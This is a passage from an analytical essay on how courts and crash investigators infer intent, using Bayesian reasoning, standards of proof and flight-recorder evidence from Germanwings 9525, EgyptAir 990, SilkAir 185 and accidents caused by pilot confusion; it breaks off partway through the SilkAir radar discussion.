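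The owners' insurance covered perils of the sea, so they had to show that one had made the hole. They suggested a collision with a submerged submarine, while the insurers suggested wear and tear. Mr Justice Bingham effectively ruled out the insurers' proposed mechanism of wear. He gave seven strong reasons for doubting the submarine but accepted it as the probable cause.

The House of Lords reversed him. Lord Brandon compared Bingham's reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's rule that, after eliminating the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. He gave three reasons why a judge should not follow it:

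1. A judge does not have to choose between the parties' stories. He can find that the party with the burden of proof has failed to discharge it.
2. Elimination works only when all the relevant facts are known. Here the hole was too deep for a diver to inspect.
3. It defies common sense to call an event extremely improbable and then find that it probably happened.

The second reason explains the third. Ruling out either the submarine or the insurers' mechanism would have made the other nearly certain only if no other cause was possible, and an old hull can fail in ways that no expert has thought of. If a judge gives the submarine a probability of 20%, the insurers' mechanism 5% and all unidentified causes 75%, the submarine is the likelier of the two proposed explanations but is still probably wrong. An accusation of intent based on elimination has the same weakness, and the UK Supreme Court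 accepted in Maughan that ruling out other causes of death does not prove suicide.

Ruling out other explanations can still help. In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the Court of Appeal considered the cause of a fire at a recycling centre. The trial judge thought it unlikely that Michael Nulty, an electrician and former part-time fireman, would drop a cigarette end among waste paper, but he thought the only other candidate, sparks from an old cable, much less likely. Lord Justice Toulson held that no rule of law makes the least unlikely cause the probable one, but he upheld the finding that the cigarette caused the fire. The cable theory needed a chain of physical coincidences, whereas the only objection to the cigarette theory was that dropping one there would have been out of character for Nulty, who had been alone in the building.

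### Bayes' rule and the cost of being wrong

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, separates the two ingredients that the older cases confused. In its odds form it reads:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which is how often something happens in general. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the act was intentional than if it was not, so evidence with a ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. Nulty's note blaming the cable is an example. The trial judge held it against him, but Toulson thought it equally consistent with guilt and innocence.

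Suppose one fatal airliner crash in 400 is deliberate (the real figure for pilot suicide depends on which flights one counts), and the evidence from a particular crash is 1,000 times more probable if the pilot crashed on purpose than if he or she did not. The odds that the crash was deliberate start at 1 to 399. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 399, or about 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

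In a hypothetical set of 400,000 crashes, 1,000 are deliberate and 399,000 are not. If the evidence appears in half of the deliberate crashes and in one in 2,000 of the others, it appears in 500 deliberate crashes and about 200 accidents. A crash with this evidence therefore has about a 71% chance of being deliberate, which is far from certain.

Whether 71% is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of intent, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a real case. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not accusing has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

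p / (1 − p) > F / M

In words, one should attribute intent when the odds of intent exceed the harm of a false accusation divided by the harm of missing real intent. *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation* similarly treats probability and utility as the two components of proof in court. The ratios below are illustrative, since courts have not fixed any. The last comes from the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

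| Standard | Assumed cost ratio | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed at a base rate of 1 in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 1 | over 50% | about 400 |
| Clear and convincing | 3 | over 75% | about 1,200 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 10 | over 91% | about 4,000 |

The evidence in the example meets the first standard, narrowly misses the second and falls well short of the third. A safety board considering a minor precaution could act on far less evidence. If an unnecessary precaution does a tenth as much harm as a missed danger, the threshold is a probability of about 9%.

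In these terms, Denning was adjusting for the relative seriousness of the two kinds of mistake, and Hoffmann was adjusting the odds before the evidence. A court can make both adjustments without double counting, as long as each has its own justification. *In re B* allows only Hoffmann's adjustment, and so in effect treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious in every civil case.

### Objections to the numbers

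Judges have mostly refused to express proof in percentages. A 2008 piece in the New Law Journal suggested that judges might privately imagine the civil standard as a range from 51% to about 90%, and require 70–80% for an allegation of fraud, but it conceded that the courts did not favour this approach. In Nulty, Toulson rejected the argument that a judge should give each possible cause a percentage. He called percentages for past events "illusory", because an event either happened or it did not.

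That argument would also rule out giving odds on a face-down card, which is already either an ace or not. Someone who has not seen the card can still sensibly put the chance of an ace at one in thirteen, because the percentage describes what that person knows. Toulson's worry about "pseudo-mathematics" is harder to answer, because nobody has counted how often innocent crashes produce a given pattern of evidence. If the ratio of 1,000 in the example should have been 500, the probability falls to 56%, and if it should have been 2,000, it rises to 83%. An honest investigator might not be able to tell which ratio is right, yet the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the clear-and-convincing line.

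Combining clues adds another source of error. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the clues are independent of each other both when intent is assumed and when accident is assumed. A single electrical failure could silence a plane's radio and disable its transponder, so an investigator who multiplies the ratios for these clues as if they were unrelated signs of a pilot hiding his position will exaggerate the case for intent.

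The base rate also raises a question of fairness. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any one spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, but few people would let the organisers win a lawsuit against a spectator chosen at random, because the figure isn't based on anything that person did. A base rate is less objectionable as a starting point, since a finding of intent then still needs evidence about the individual. In most cases of suspected intent the base rate is also low, which favours the accused.

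The standard of proof can also distort the base rate. When English coroners had to be sure before recording suicide, they entered open conclusions in some deaths that were probably suicides, so Lady Arden expected the suicide figures to be too low. Crash statistics have the same problem wherever investigators leave a suspicious crash unexplained. Somebody who uses those statistics to estimate the likelihood of intent before weighing the evidence will start too low, find the next doubtful case unproved, and leave it out of the count as well.

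## What flight data show about deliberate and confused pilots

After an airliner crash, most of the evidence about what the pilots did comes from two crash-protected devices. The flight data recorder stores the state of the aircraft and its controls, and the cockpit voice recorder stores sound from the cockpit microphones. Together they often show what a pilot did, and when, to the second. They give much less evidence of what he intended, because a confused pilot may move the controls in the same way as one who wants to crash.

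### What the recorders capture

The Germanwings Airbus that crashed in the French Alps in March 2015 had a data recorder that kept at least 25 hours of about 600 measurements, such as altitude, engine speed and autopilot settings. Its voice recorder kept two hours of sound, with the last half-hour in better quality and on separate tracks for each pilot's microphone. These details come from the French air-accident bureau's final report, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016). Older aircraft may record far less. American rules required the Atlas Air cargo Boeing 767 that crashed in Texas in 2019 to record only 34 measurements, compared with 88 for aircraft certified after August 2002, according to the NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020).

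Flight recordings can fail to show what a pilot saw or did. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the data recorder stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand display but not on the right-hand one, which was in front of the pilot who was flying. The Atlas recorder stored the position of the left control column only, but the pilot who pushed was probably the one on the right. After the Germanwings crash, the BEA flew a similar Airbus to collect cockpit noises and compare them with the voice recording. It detected more than a hundred noises from the time after the captain left the cockpit but could not identify the vast majority.

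The NTSB has asked for cockpit cameras since 2000, but in 2018 the US aviation regulator said it would not require them. The regulator was considering a rule that recorders store more switch positions and screen displays. The NTSB checked that idea against eight earlier accidents and incidents and judged that it would have been enough for three, but that the other five needed a camera. A camera in the Atlas cockpit could have shown whether a pilot's wrist touched a particular switch, but not what he thought the aircraft was doing.

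### Signs of a deliberate act

Investigators who suspect a deliberate crash look for several features in the recordings:

- An action that automation cannot perform, since this rules out a fault in the autopilot.
- A control that needs two movements. A pilot has to lift a Boeing fuel switch, such as those on the Air India jet that crashed in 2025, over a stop before it will move, so a stray elbow is unlikely to shift it.
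- Steps in an order that serves the crash, because a fumble rarely has a sequence.
- Sustained input against recovery, when the pilot keeps doing the harmful thing despite alarms or a colleague's efforts.
- Absence of surprise. People who don't expect an emergency usually say something.
- Rehearsal, meaning that the pilot tried out some of the steps beforehand.

### Germanwings flight 9525

The Germanwings case has all of these features. The Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board and had levelled off at 38,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit. Twenty-nine seconds after the cockpit door opened, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, changed the autopilot's selected altitude to 100 feet, the lowest it will accept. To start that kind of descent, a pilot must pull the altitude knob as well as turn it. The aircraft descended under autopilot for just over ten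 minutes before it crashed, killing everyone on board.

Lubitz also changed the speed settings, twice within 40 seconds of someone trying to reach him. An air traffic controller first asked about the descent at 9:33:47, and 36 seconds later the selected speed rose to 323 knots. Someone asked to enter the cockpit at 9:34:31, and 32 seconds later the selected speed rose again, to the maximum of 350 knots. He never answered the radio, although civil controllers called eleven times and military controllers three times. The recorder picked up knocking, a muffled voice asking him to open the door and finally violent blows on it.

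There were two innocent explanations to exclude. He might have passed out, but an unconscious man could not have altered the speed settings, and his breathing is audible until seven seconds before impact. Or he might have descended because the cabin had lost pressure. That would explain a rapid descent to a height where people can breathe, but hardly an altitude setting of 100 feet over the Alps, and the data show no fault that could have contributed to the crash. He also did not answer the radio, which he would have had every reason to do in a real emergency.

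The evidence about the door is weaker. A pilot can disable the keypad for five minutes by moving a switch to its lock position, but the BEA could not identify the sound of that switch in the recording. Even without the switch, the door stays locked if nobody in the cockpit responds to a routine request. The emergency code, which opens the door unless a pilot refuses, would normally sound a buzzer for up to 15 seconds, and the recording contains only one buzz, lasting one second. Lubitz may have disabled the keypad after the routine request, or nobody may have entered the emergency code, but in either case he did not let the captain in.

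The BEA also found in the data from that morning's flight to Barcelona that Lubitz had set the altitude to 100 feet while the captain was out of the cockpit. He did so five times in about four minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germanwings crash copilot tried descent on earlier flight, report says* (2015). The autopilot was in a mode that ignored the setting, so the aircraft's path did not change, and French controllers could not see the selected altitude on their screens. Lubitz moved it to 25,000 feet two seconds before the captain asked to come back in. He may have seen the captain coming on a cockpit screen that showed the area outside the door.

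The report says only that these actions "may be interpreted as a rehearsal for suicide". That caution is reasonable, because the altitude setting also went up to its maximum of 49,000 feet at one point, as it might if a bored pilot were playing with the knob. But about two hours later, again as soon as he was alone, he chose the same unusually low setting and this time made it take effect, which counts against boredom. Airlines collect the same data from routine flights for their own analysis, so one could check how often pilots do this innocently. If they almost never do, the earlier selections are strong evidence of a rehearsal.

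The BEA attributed the crash to a deliberate and planned act by the co-pilot. Its list of earlier events includes a similar crash of a Mozambican airliner in 2013, in which somebody set the autopilot to descend into the ground and the voice recorder picked up repeated knocking.

### Pilots who did harm by mistake

Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 carrying cargo, was descending towards Houston on 23 February 2019 when its autopilot went into go-around mode, which adds thrust and raises the nose so that crews can abandon a landing. The first officer was probably holding a lever near the switch for this mode, and the NTSB thinks light turbulence pushed his wrist or watch against the switch. Neither pilot remarked on the change. A few seconds later one of them, almost certainly the first officer, pushed the control column forward hard enough to override the autopilot. The nose dropped to 49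 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft hit a marsh 32 seconds after the mode changed, killing all three people on board.

Some of the data could have come from a deliberate dive. The thrust levers moved faster than the automatic system can move them, so a pilot was moving them by hand. For about ten seconds, the left and right halves of the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, were at different angles. Splitting them takes about 70 pounds of force on one control column, and the split suggests that the captain and the first officer were working against each other.

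The NTSB instead concluded that the first officer had a false sense of pitch. The organs of the inner ear respond to gravity and acceleration together and cannot tell them apart, so a pilot who is speeding up in cloud may feel that the aircraft is tilting backwards. The size of the effect is roughly:

Apparent nose-up angle = arctan(forward acceleration ÷ vertical load)

The peak forward acceleration on the Atlas flight was 0.27 g, where 1 g is the strength of normal gravity. At a normal vertical load of 1 g, that would feel like tilting back about 15 degrees. Pushing the nose down reduces the vertical load, making the pilot lighter in his seat. If the load fell to 0.5 g, the same acceleration would feel like a tilt of 28 degrees, so pushing would strengthen the sensation that had made him push.

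His words fit this account. He said "oh" and "whoa", asked where his speed was and then called out that they were stalling. In a stall the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot should lower the nose. The aircraft was flying at more than 250 knots and was nowhere near a stall, but he was pushing the nose down, with far too much force, as if it were stalling. He spoke several seconds after he started pushing, so his words are weaker evidence about his first push than about the later ones. Instructors at several employers had described him as overwhelmed and impulsive when something unexpected happened in training. Seven seconds before the recording ended, both halves of the elevator began moving towards nose-up. They reached the limit about two seconds later and stayed there, so by then he was no longer pushing against the captain.

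On Air France flight 447, the pilot kept pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying, a co-pilot in the right-hand seat, raised the nose and climbed. The other co-pilot told him several times to descend. He made some nose-down inputs, but they were not enough, and the aircraft stalled. According to the BEA's final report, the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break while he kept making nose-up inputs. When his colleague took the controls, he took them back almost at once without a word. An investigator with only that part of the record might think he was deliberately preventing his colleague from saving the aircraft.

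The warning was also misleading. It stopped when the stall became so deep that the airspeed readings were invalid, and it started again when he lowered the nose and the readings recovered, so to him the right action seemed to set off the alarm. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned the warning, the shaking that comes before a stall, or the stall itself. The chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said the co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall (DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012)). Investigators had all 1,300 measurements within days of recovering the recorders in 2011, but the BEA still set up a new group, including a doctor and a specialist in cognitive science, to work out why the pilots had behaved as they did. The BEA's final report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, attributes the excessive inputs to the startle effect and emotional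 shock.

The captain of TransAsia flight 235 followed a sensible procedure on the wrong engine. The propeller aircraft lost power in its right engine just after leaving Taipei on 4 February 2015. The captain, who was flying, announced he would "pull back number one", the healthy left engine, and did. When his colleague said number two had failed, the captain replied "okay" but left the throttle where it was, according to the official timeline quoted by Code7700, a website for pilots. He shut the left engine down 46 seconds after the right engine's propeller had automatically turned edge-on to the wind, as pilots would want after a failure (AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015)).

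Eight seconds before impact, the TransAsia pilot said, "Wow pulled back the wrong side throttle" (Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Shows TransAsia Pilot Confirmed Shutting Off Wrong Engine* (2015)). The crash killed 43 of the 58 people on board. The final report attributed the crash to many contributing factors that ended in a stall, according to Gulf News.

Pilots have also disabled both engines by mistake. On 30 June 1987 a Delta Air Lines 767 was climbing out of Los Angeles when a warning appeared about the engines' electronic controls. The captain meant to switch off those controls but moved the two fuel switches instead, and both engines stopped. The aircraft sank to about 600 feet above the Pacific before the crew restarted them, and nobody was hurt. A similar mistake had a much worse outcome in 2023, when a pilot of an ATR turboprop approaching Pokhara in Nepal moved the wrong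 levers and both engines stopped driving the aircraft. ATR's *Final report* (2024) attributes the loss of power to "an inappropriate action on the engine conditioning lever".

### Which features separate the cases

The table adds one more feature to the list, whether the pilot tried to undo what he had done.

| Feature | Germanwings (deliberate) | Atlas Air | Air France | TransAsia | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
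| Action by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than one movement needed | Turn knob, then pull | No | No | Throttle, then shutdown | Two fuel switches |
| Ordered steps | Yes, towards the crash | No | No | Yes, but on the wrong engine | Yes, responding to a warning |
| Sustained input against recovery | About 10 minutes | About 18 seconds | Much of the descent | Throttle stayed back | No |
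| Absence of surprise | Silent throughout | No | Silent about the stall | No | Not known |
| Rehearsal | Probably | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Tried to undo it | No | Yes, too late | Partly | Yes, too late | Yes, in time |

Every pilot in the table moved the controls by hand, most of them deliberately, but a deliberate movement does not show that the pilot meant to crash. Operating a switch that needs two movements does not show it either. A stop on the switch guards against a knock like the one that probably started the Atlas accident, but a pilot who thinks he is holding a different switch may well lift it over the stop too. The extra movement might alert him if the switch he wanted works differently, so it is some evidence that he knew which switch he was moving, though weaker evidence than people tend to assume.

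Sustained input also does not settle whether a pilot acted deliberately. The BEA's list includes a Japan Airlines captain with schizophrenia who in 1982 pushed the control column forward with both hands while his co-pilot tried to pull it back. On Atlas Air 3591, the first officer pushed while his captain apparently pulled. This pattern occurs in both deliberate and mistaken crashes, so its weight as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs in the deliberate ones, and a handful of cases is too few to tell.

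Orderly steps are evidence of intent only when their order makes no sense except as a way to crash. The TransAsia captain followed the normal steps for an engine failure, which would have been correct had he chosen the other engine. Lubitz waited until he was alone, started a descent to the ground and sped up when people tried to reach him, which matches no emergency procedure.

A pilot's silence is useful evidence of intent if it is total. The confused Air France pilots said nothing about the stall but talked throughout about their speeds, their displays and who had the controls. Attempts to undo the act are good evidence of a mistake, but a pilot who never understands what is wrong may not make any, and one who crashes on purpose could change his mind and try to recover. Rehearsal on an earlier flight is probably the most persuasive evidence of intent, but it is rare, and investigators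 can find it only if that flight is still on the recorder.

A more general test is to look for a belief that would have made the action sensible, and check it against what the pilot could see, what he said and what he did next. A stall would have justified some of the Atlas first officer's pushing, and a failed left engine would have justified what the TransAsia captain did. The belief is harder to state for Air France 447, which may be why the BEA needed its extra group. Nobody has found a belief that explains the altitude, the speed, the radio and the door together in the Germanwings case.

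The test's weakness is that an inventive investigator can usually think of some false belief to explain the pilot's actions. The test therefore works best when the pilot said something that reveals the belief, or had time to react when the truth became clear. If a pilot silently pushed the nose down while a colleague pulled against him, and there was no earlier flight to compare, the record would look much like the Atlas one without the first officer's words. The American and Egyptian investigators of EgyptAir 990 had to interpret a dive close to this.

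## EgyptAir 990 and SilkAir 185

EgyptAir flight 990 and SilkAir flight 185 both dived from cruising height with no bad weather to explain it. American investigators attributed each dive to a pilot, but in each case investigators from another country did not. The EgyptAir recorders ran through the dive, so investigators disagreed about what the data meant. The SilkAir recorders stopped before the dive began, so investigators argued over radar returns, a damaged screw and the captain's private life.

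### The EgyptAir dive

EgyptAir 990, a Boeing 767, left New York for Cairo early on 31 October 1999 and crashed into the Atlantic about 60 miles south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had the right to investigate because the aircraft was Egyptian and crashed in international waters, but it asked the NTSB to do so.

The ten-hour flight needed two crews. About 20 minutes after takeoff Gamil El Batouty, the relief crew's first officer, offered to take over the co-pilot's seat. EgyptAir crews usually changed after three or four hours, and the man he replaced was surprised but agreed. According to the NTSB, El Batouty was 59, had been a chief flying instructor and had more than 5,000 hours on the 767. At 1:48 a.m. Captain Ahmed El Habashy went to the toilet. The recorders then captured these events:

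| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:48:40 | El Batouty quietly says "I rely on God" |
| 1:49:45 | The autopilot disconnects, and the aircraft stays level |
| 1:49:48 | He repeats the phrase |
| 1:49:53 | Both throttles move to idle |
| 1:49:54 | Both elevators move nose-down and the dive begins |
| 1:49:57 to 1:50:08 | He says the phrase nine more times |
| 1:50:06 | The captain, coming back, asks what is happening |
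| 1:50:15 | The elevators start moving back towards neutral |
| 1:50:21 | The elevators split, the left one nose-up and the right one nose-down, and both engines' fuel switches move to cutoff |
| 1:50:24 to 1:50:26 | The throttles go fully forward and the speedbrakes come out; the captain asks whether El Batouty shut the engines |
| 1:50:32 to 1:50:37 | The captain says "pull with me" three times, and the elevators stay split |
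| 1:50:38 | The recordings end, because the stopped engines no longer supply power |

Radar showed the aircraft coming out of the dive at about 16,000 feet, climbing to about 25,000 and then falling again into the sea.

### Testing the elevators

The NTSB first asked whether the elevators could have moved by themselves. On a 767, three hydraulic actuators drive the elevators on each side. If one actuator fails, the other two can overpower it, but if two fail in the same direction, they overpower the third. The engineers reviewed a long list of possible faults and kept four that might push the nose down. Each needs two failures, and the engineers placed all of these failures on the right side for the tests.

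In the first three scenarios, two faulty actuators push the elevator down and the working one pushes it up, so the net force is that of one actuator pushing down. The elevator settles where air pressure balances that force, which at the aircraft's speed of 280 knots would be at about 6 degrees nose-down. In the fourth scenario, a control cable both jams and breaks. The engineers reproduced all four on a real 767 on the ground and calculated what would have happened in flight.

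| Failure on the right side | Right elevator, nose-down | Left elevator, nose-down |
|---|---|---|
| Two actuators lose their link to the controls | about 6° | stays where it was |
| Two actuators jam | about 6° | about 4° |
| One jams and one loses its link | about 6° | about 2.1° |
| Control cable jams and breaks | 1.4° to 5.0° | 1.2° to 3.9° |
| Recorded on flight 990 | about 3.8° | about 3.4° |

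The recorded average was 3.6 degrees, well short of 6. The first three scenarios fit only if the NTSB's figures for the air's force on the elevator were wrong by about 79%, but flight tests had confirmed those figures at the speed where the first movement happened.

The later movements are also hard to explain by a mechanical failure. As the aircraft sped up, the air would have pushed a failed elevator back towards neutral. According to the flight data, the elevators instead moved further down, to about 5.5 degrees, and then came up together through neutral. A failed elevator would not have responded to a pilot pulling the nose up. One version of the cable failure matched the data, but only for a few seconds. Pilots from Boeing, EgyptAir, the US aviation regulator and the NTSB also flew the first three failures in a simulator and recovered from all of them, even when they waited 20 seconds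 to respond.

### From the elevators to the pilot

The board then considered who had moved the controls. The autopilot had disconnected without sounding its warning, which means a pilot disconnected it by hand. The throttles moved back at about 25 degrees per second, but the autothrottle, which adjusts them automatically, can move them at only 10.5. They also went further back than the autothrottle could have moved them. And they moved about a second before the elevators, so El Batouty was not cutting the power in response to a dive that had already begun.

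This evidence points to El Batouty only if he was alone in the cockpit. EgyptAir argued that at least three crew members were there during the descent. Soon after the captain left, the microphone picked up three faint syllables, which four Arabic-speaking members of the transcript group heard as "control it" and one English speaker heard as something like "hydraulic". The pitch and resonance were closest to El Batouty's, but the sample was too short to identify the speaker. The NTSB found no later speech from anyone except El Batouty and the captain, and thought it extremely unlikely that another pilot would have said nothing as the dive began.

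The NTSB also counted it against El Batouty that nobody tried to recover for the first 28 seconds. That period seems to end when the elevators passed neutral, but by the board's own timeline they had started moving back about six seconds earlier, probably because the captain was pulling. El Batouty was alone for only about the first 12 seconds of the dive. That is still a long time for a former instructor to leave a dive uncorrected, and towards the end of it the elevators moved further nose-down. The NTSB suggested that he pushed harder as the captain came in, but the movement seems to have begun a second or so before the captain's first recorded words, so El Batouty may not have been reacting to him.

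The evidence from his voice is weaker. People's pitch tends to rise under stress, and the NTSB treats a rise of about 30% as the first level of stress and 50% or more as the second. El Batouty's rose by no more than 25% during the emergency. The captain's rose by 29% when he first asked what was happening and by 47% to 65% in his later orders. So pitch hardly distinguishes the two men at the moment the captain returned. They differed in the next 30 seconds, when El Batouty did not answer the captain's questions and then replied calmly, once, that the engines were shut.

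The phrase the relief first officer repeated did the most damage to his public reputation. Investigators first translated the Arabic *Tawakkalt ala Allah* as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell. They changed it to "I rely on God" after Egyptian officials explained that people commonly say it when starting an everyday task. An innocent pilot is about as likely to say such an ordinary phrase as a suicidal one, so its meaning shows very little. The board relied on its timing and delivery. A devout man might well pray in a sudden emergency, but the recorders show nothing wrong when he first said it at 1:48:40, 74 seconds before the dive. He also kept an even rhythm as the aircraft fell.

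The last part of the NTSB's case is the elevator split, in which the left elevator was nose-up and the right nose-down. As on the Atlas Air 767, the split suggests that the pilots were working against each other, with the captain's column moving the left elevator and the co-pilot's moving the right. When the captain apparently took one hand off his column to work the throttles, the left elevator became less nose-up and the right one more nose-down, as would happen if the co-pilot were still pushing. The fuel switches moved to cutoff at about the same time as the split. The captain sounded surprised to find the engines off, so the board concluded that El Batouty had shut them down.

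The words that follow are harder to interpret. The captain said what translators rendered literally as "get away in the engines", and then "shut the engines". EgyptAir interpreted this as two pilots working together. But the order came about six seconds after the switches had moved, so El Batouty was not obeying it. A crew that believed both engines had failed might have reason to touch those switches. Boeing considered that possibility, along with a response to oil-pressure warnings, and found that the crew's actions did not match its procedures.

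### Egypt's case

In its own report, *Report of Investigation of Accident*, the Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority stated flatly that El Batouty did not dive the aircraft on purpose. It wrote that the evidence pointed to a mechanical defect but did not allow a firm conclusion, and that he might have been avoiding another object in the air.

The physical evidence for a defect came from the elevator controls. Each actuator receives commands through a bellcrank, a pivoted lever whose rivets are meant to break if the actuator jams and a pilot pulls against it. Salvage crews found broken rivets in the right-hand bellcranks, and in one actuator a sheared pin and a spring with a coil out of place. A pilot fighting a double jam might cause roughly this damage. EgyptAir suggested that one actuator had failed earlier without anyone noticing and that a second jammed just before the dive.

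The NTSB answered each point. All five recovered bellcranks had broken rivets, including the two from the left side, where nobody suspected a jam, so the impact probably broke them. The gap around the displaced spring measured 0.123 inches and the spring wire only 0.031, so even two stray coils would not have filled it. The surfaces also had no scrape marks. An earlier failure of one actuator would have left the two elevators slightly out of line, but the recorded difference was only 47% of what such a failure would produce in flight, and 27% on the ground.

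Egypt had a stronger case about the last part of the dive. Boeing had no confirmed data for the 767 above Mach 0.91, or 91% of the speed of sound, and the aircraft reached a calculated Mach 0.99. In a reply that the NTSB attached to its report, Egypt's investigators complained that the board blamed aerodynamic forces for odd movements of the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, but would not accept the same explanation for the split elevators. They asked for wind-tunnel tests and did not get them. Boeing gave reasons for treating the two surfaces differently in its calculations, and the aircraft's motion closely followed each elevator's recorded position, which suggests that the readings were genuine. Tests at the right speed would have been better evidence than either side had, but they would not have affected conclusions about the start of the dive, when the aircraft was well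 within the tested range.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the left elevator moved abnormally before the autopilot disconnected. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority reported that it moved rapidly by 0.7 degrees at 1:49:36, nine seconds before the disconnection, which might have made a pilot distrust the autopilot and disconnect it. The NTSB wrote that the data contained no unusual or alarming elevator movement before the disconnection. Even if the Egyptian reading is right, it explains only why the pilot took manual control and not why the aircraft dived, because the aircraft flew level for eight seconds after the disconnection.

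The theory of a near-collision could not be fully tested. Four of the five radar sites that detected the aircraft had no returns crossing its path, and the NTSB attributed stray returns at the fifth to radio interference from another radar. Egypt's team made 18 requests for radar data and said American officials had refused eight because the material was classified.

EgyptAir also argued that El Batouty had no known motive and that his behaviour did not fit a deliberate crash. He had not locked the cockpit door, he pulled the power back when more power would have steepened the descent, and he could have pushed the nose down harder. These points are some evidence against intent, especially compared with the Germanwings flight, where the door was locked and the speed was increased. But somebody acting on impulse might not crash an aircraft efficiently.

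National interest probably influenced what each side looked for, since a mechanical fault would have embarrassed Boeing and a suicide would have embarrassed EgyptAir and Egypt. The Egyptian team did find a real hazard by persisting. In June 2000 it wrote to the US regulator about the bellcranks, and tests then showed that the routine check could miss a broken rivet. The regulator ordered inspections, which found failed rivets on several other 767s. The regulator said it had no information linking failed rivets to the crash, and the recorded 3.6 degrees remains the best reason to think they did not cause it.

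### A cause without a reason

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB found that EgyptAir 990 left cruising flight and hit the sea "as a result of the relief first officer's flight control inputs", and said it had not determined the reason for his actions. In its analysis, the board wrote more explicitly that it had reached no conclusion about his intent or motivation.

That is less evasive than it looks, because the evidence against him is stronger on some questions than on others. The data show fairly convincingly who moved the controls, and they make it unlikely that he was reacting to a fault in the aircraft. But a pilot can misunderstand what a working aircraft is doing. The Atlas Air co-pilot pushed a working 767 into a marsh, apparently because he misjudged its attitude. A medical or mental crisis might also leave no trace in elevator data. No one has proposed a false belief that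 fits the early throttle movement, the silence and the fuel switches together, so intent is the most natural explanation, though it is still inferred from what he failed to do and say.

The board could name a cause without going further. The Egyptians, who had read the draft as an accusation of deliberate action, objected that it did not discuss motive or intent. The final wording partly meets that objection. It would even be compatible with Egypt's idea that the pilot was swerving to avoid something, because his control inputs would still have caused the crash. The two governments' real disagreement is over whether a pilot moved the elevators at all, and the NTSB has much the stronger argument on that question.

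### SilkAir 185 and the missing data

On 19 December 1997, SilkAir flight 185, a nearly new Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore, dived into the Musi River in Sumatra, killing all 104 people on board. Tsu Way Ming was the captain and Duncan Ward the co-pilot. The relatives of six victims refused to settle and sued the airline, so much of the evidence appears in the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Clarke Beryl Claire v SilkAir (Singapore) Pte Ltd (No 2)* (2001).

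The cockpit voice recorder stopped at 9:05:15 Greenwich time, and the flight data recorder stopped at 9:11:33. Between those times, Ward answered a controller normally. Radar showed the aircraft still level at 35,000 feet at 9:12:09. Eight seconds later it was 400 feet lower. The last radar return, at 9:12:41, showed it at 19,500 feet.

The families argued that a pilot had pulled the recorders' circuit breakers to hide what he was about to do. Neither recorder had malfunctioned, and both had probably lost power, but nobody found out why. The manufacturer heard no circuit breaker click on the voice recording, but a later test showed that cockpit noise could have masked one. A broken wire could also have stopped the voice recorder.

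SilkAir's main expert, Denis Howe, a retired professor of aircraft design, suggested that a spreading electrical failure had stopped the recorders, and noted that the transponder, which answers the radar, had gone silent too. Singapore's Court of Appeal accepted that such a failure was as likely as sabotage, and remarked that the transponder had stopped at about the same time as the recorders. But by the High Court's times, the transponder kept working for over seven minutes after the first recorder stopped and for more than a minute after the second. A spreading failure could still explain this, but it would have to be slow and leave the radio working.

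### The trim and the radar

The second clue was the setting of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pilots move with a motor-driven screw to trim the aircraft. Before the data recorder stopped, the setting was about 4.5 units. In the wreckage, investigators found the screw at 2.5, the furthest nose-down position that the electric trim switch allows. Somebody would have had to hold the switch for eight to ten seconds to move it that far. In simulations, that change combined with a turn of the ailerons produced a descent like the one on radar, and the aircraft kept spiralling down even after the pilot let go of the controls.

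Howe thought that the screw might have turned after the pilots last adjusted it. The tail had shaken apart in the air, and laboratory tests at Cranfield in England suggested that a nut broken loose like this could spin along its screw. He put the setting at impact at about 3.05 units and thought it might have been higher when the dive began. One of the families' experts replied that 3.05 would still mean holding the switch for about seven seconds and would still produce a steep dive. That reply addresses the difference between 2.5 and 3.05, but not Howe's larger point that if the nut could turn freely, its final position is weak evidence of what a pilot chose.

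The radar evidence had been corrected three times over, by the radar's manufacturer, Boeing and the NTSB, and one point had moved by two and a half miles. Howe argued that the corrected data had to be wrong because they implied that the 737 had broken the sound barrier. The arithmetic is roughly as follows. Between the return at 34,600 feet and the last one, 24 seconds later, the aircraft fell 15,100 feet, an average of about 630 feet per second. Howe put its rate of descent at the start of that interval at about 133 feet per second. If it accelerated steadily, its final vertical speed was

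2 × 630 − 133 ≈ 1,130 feet per second

Sound travels at roughly 1,040 feet per second at that height. Howe's own estimate of the final speed was 1,200.

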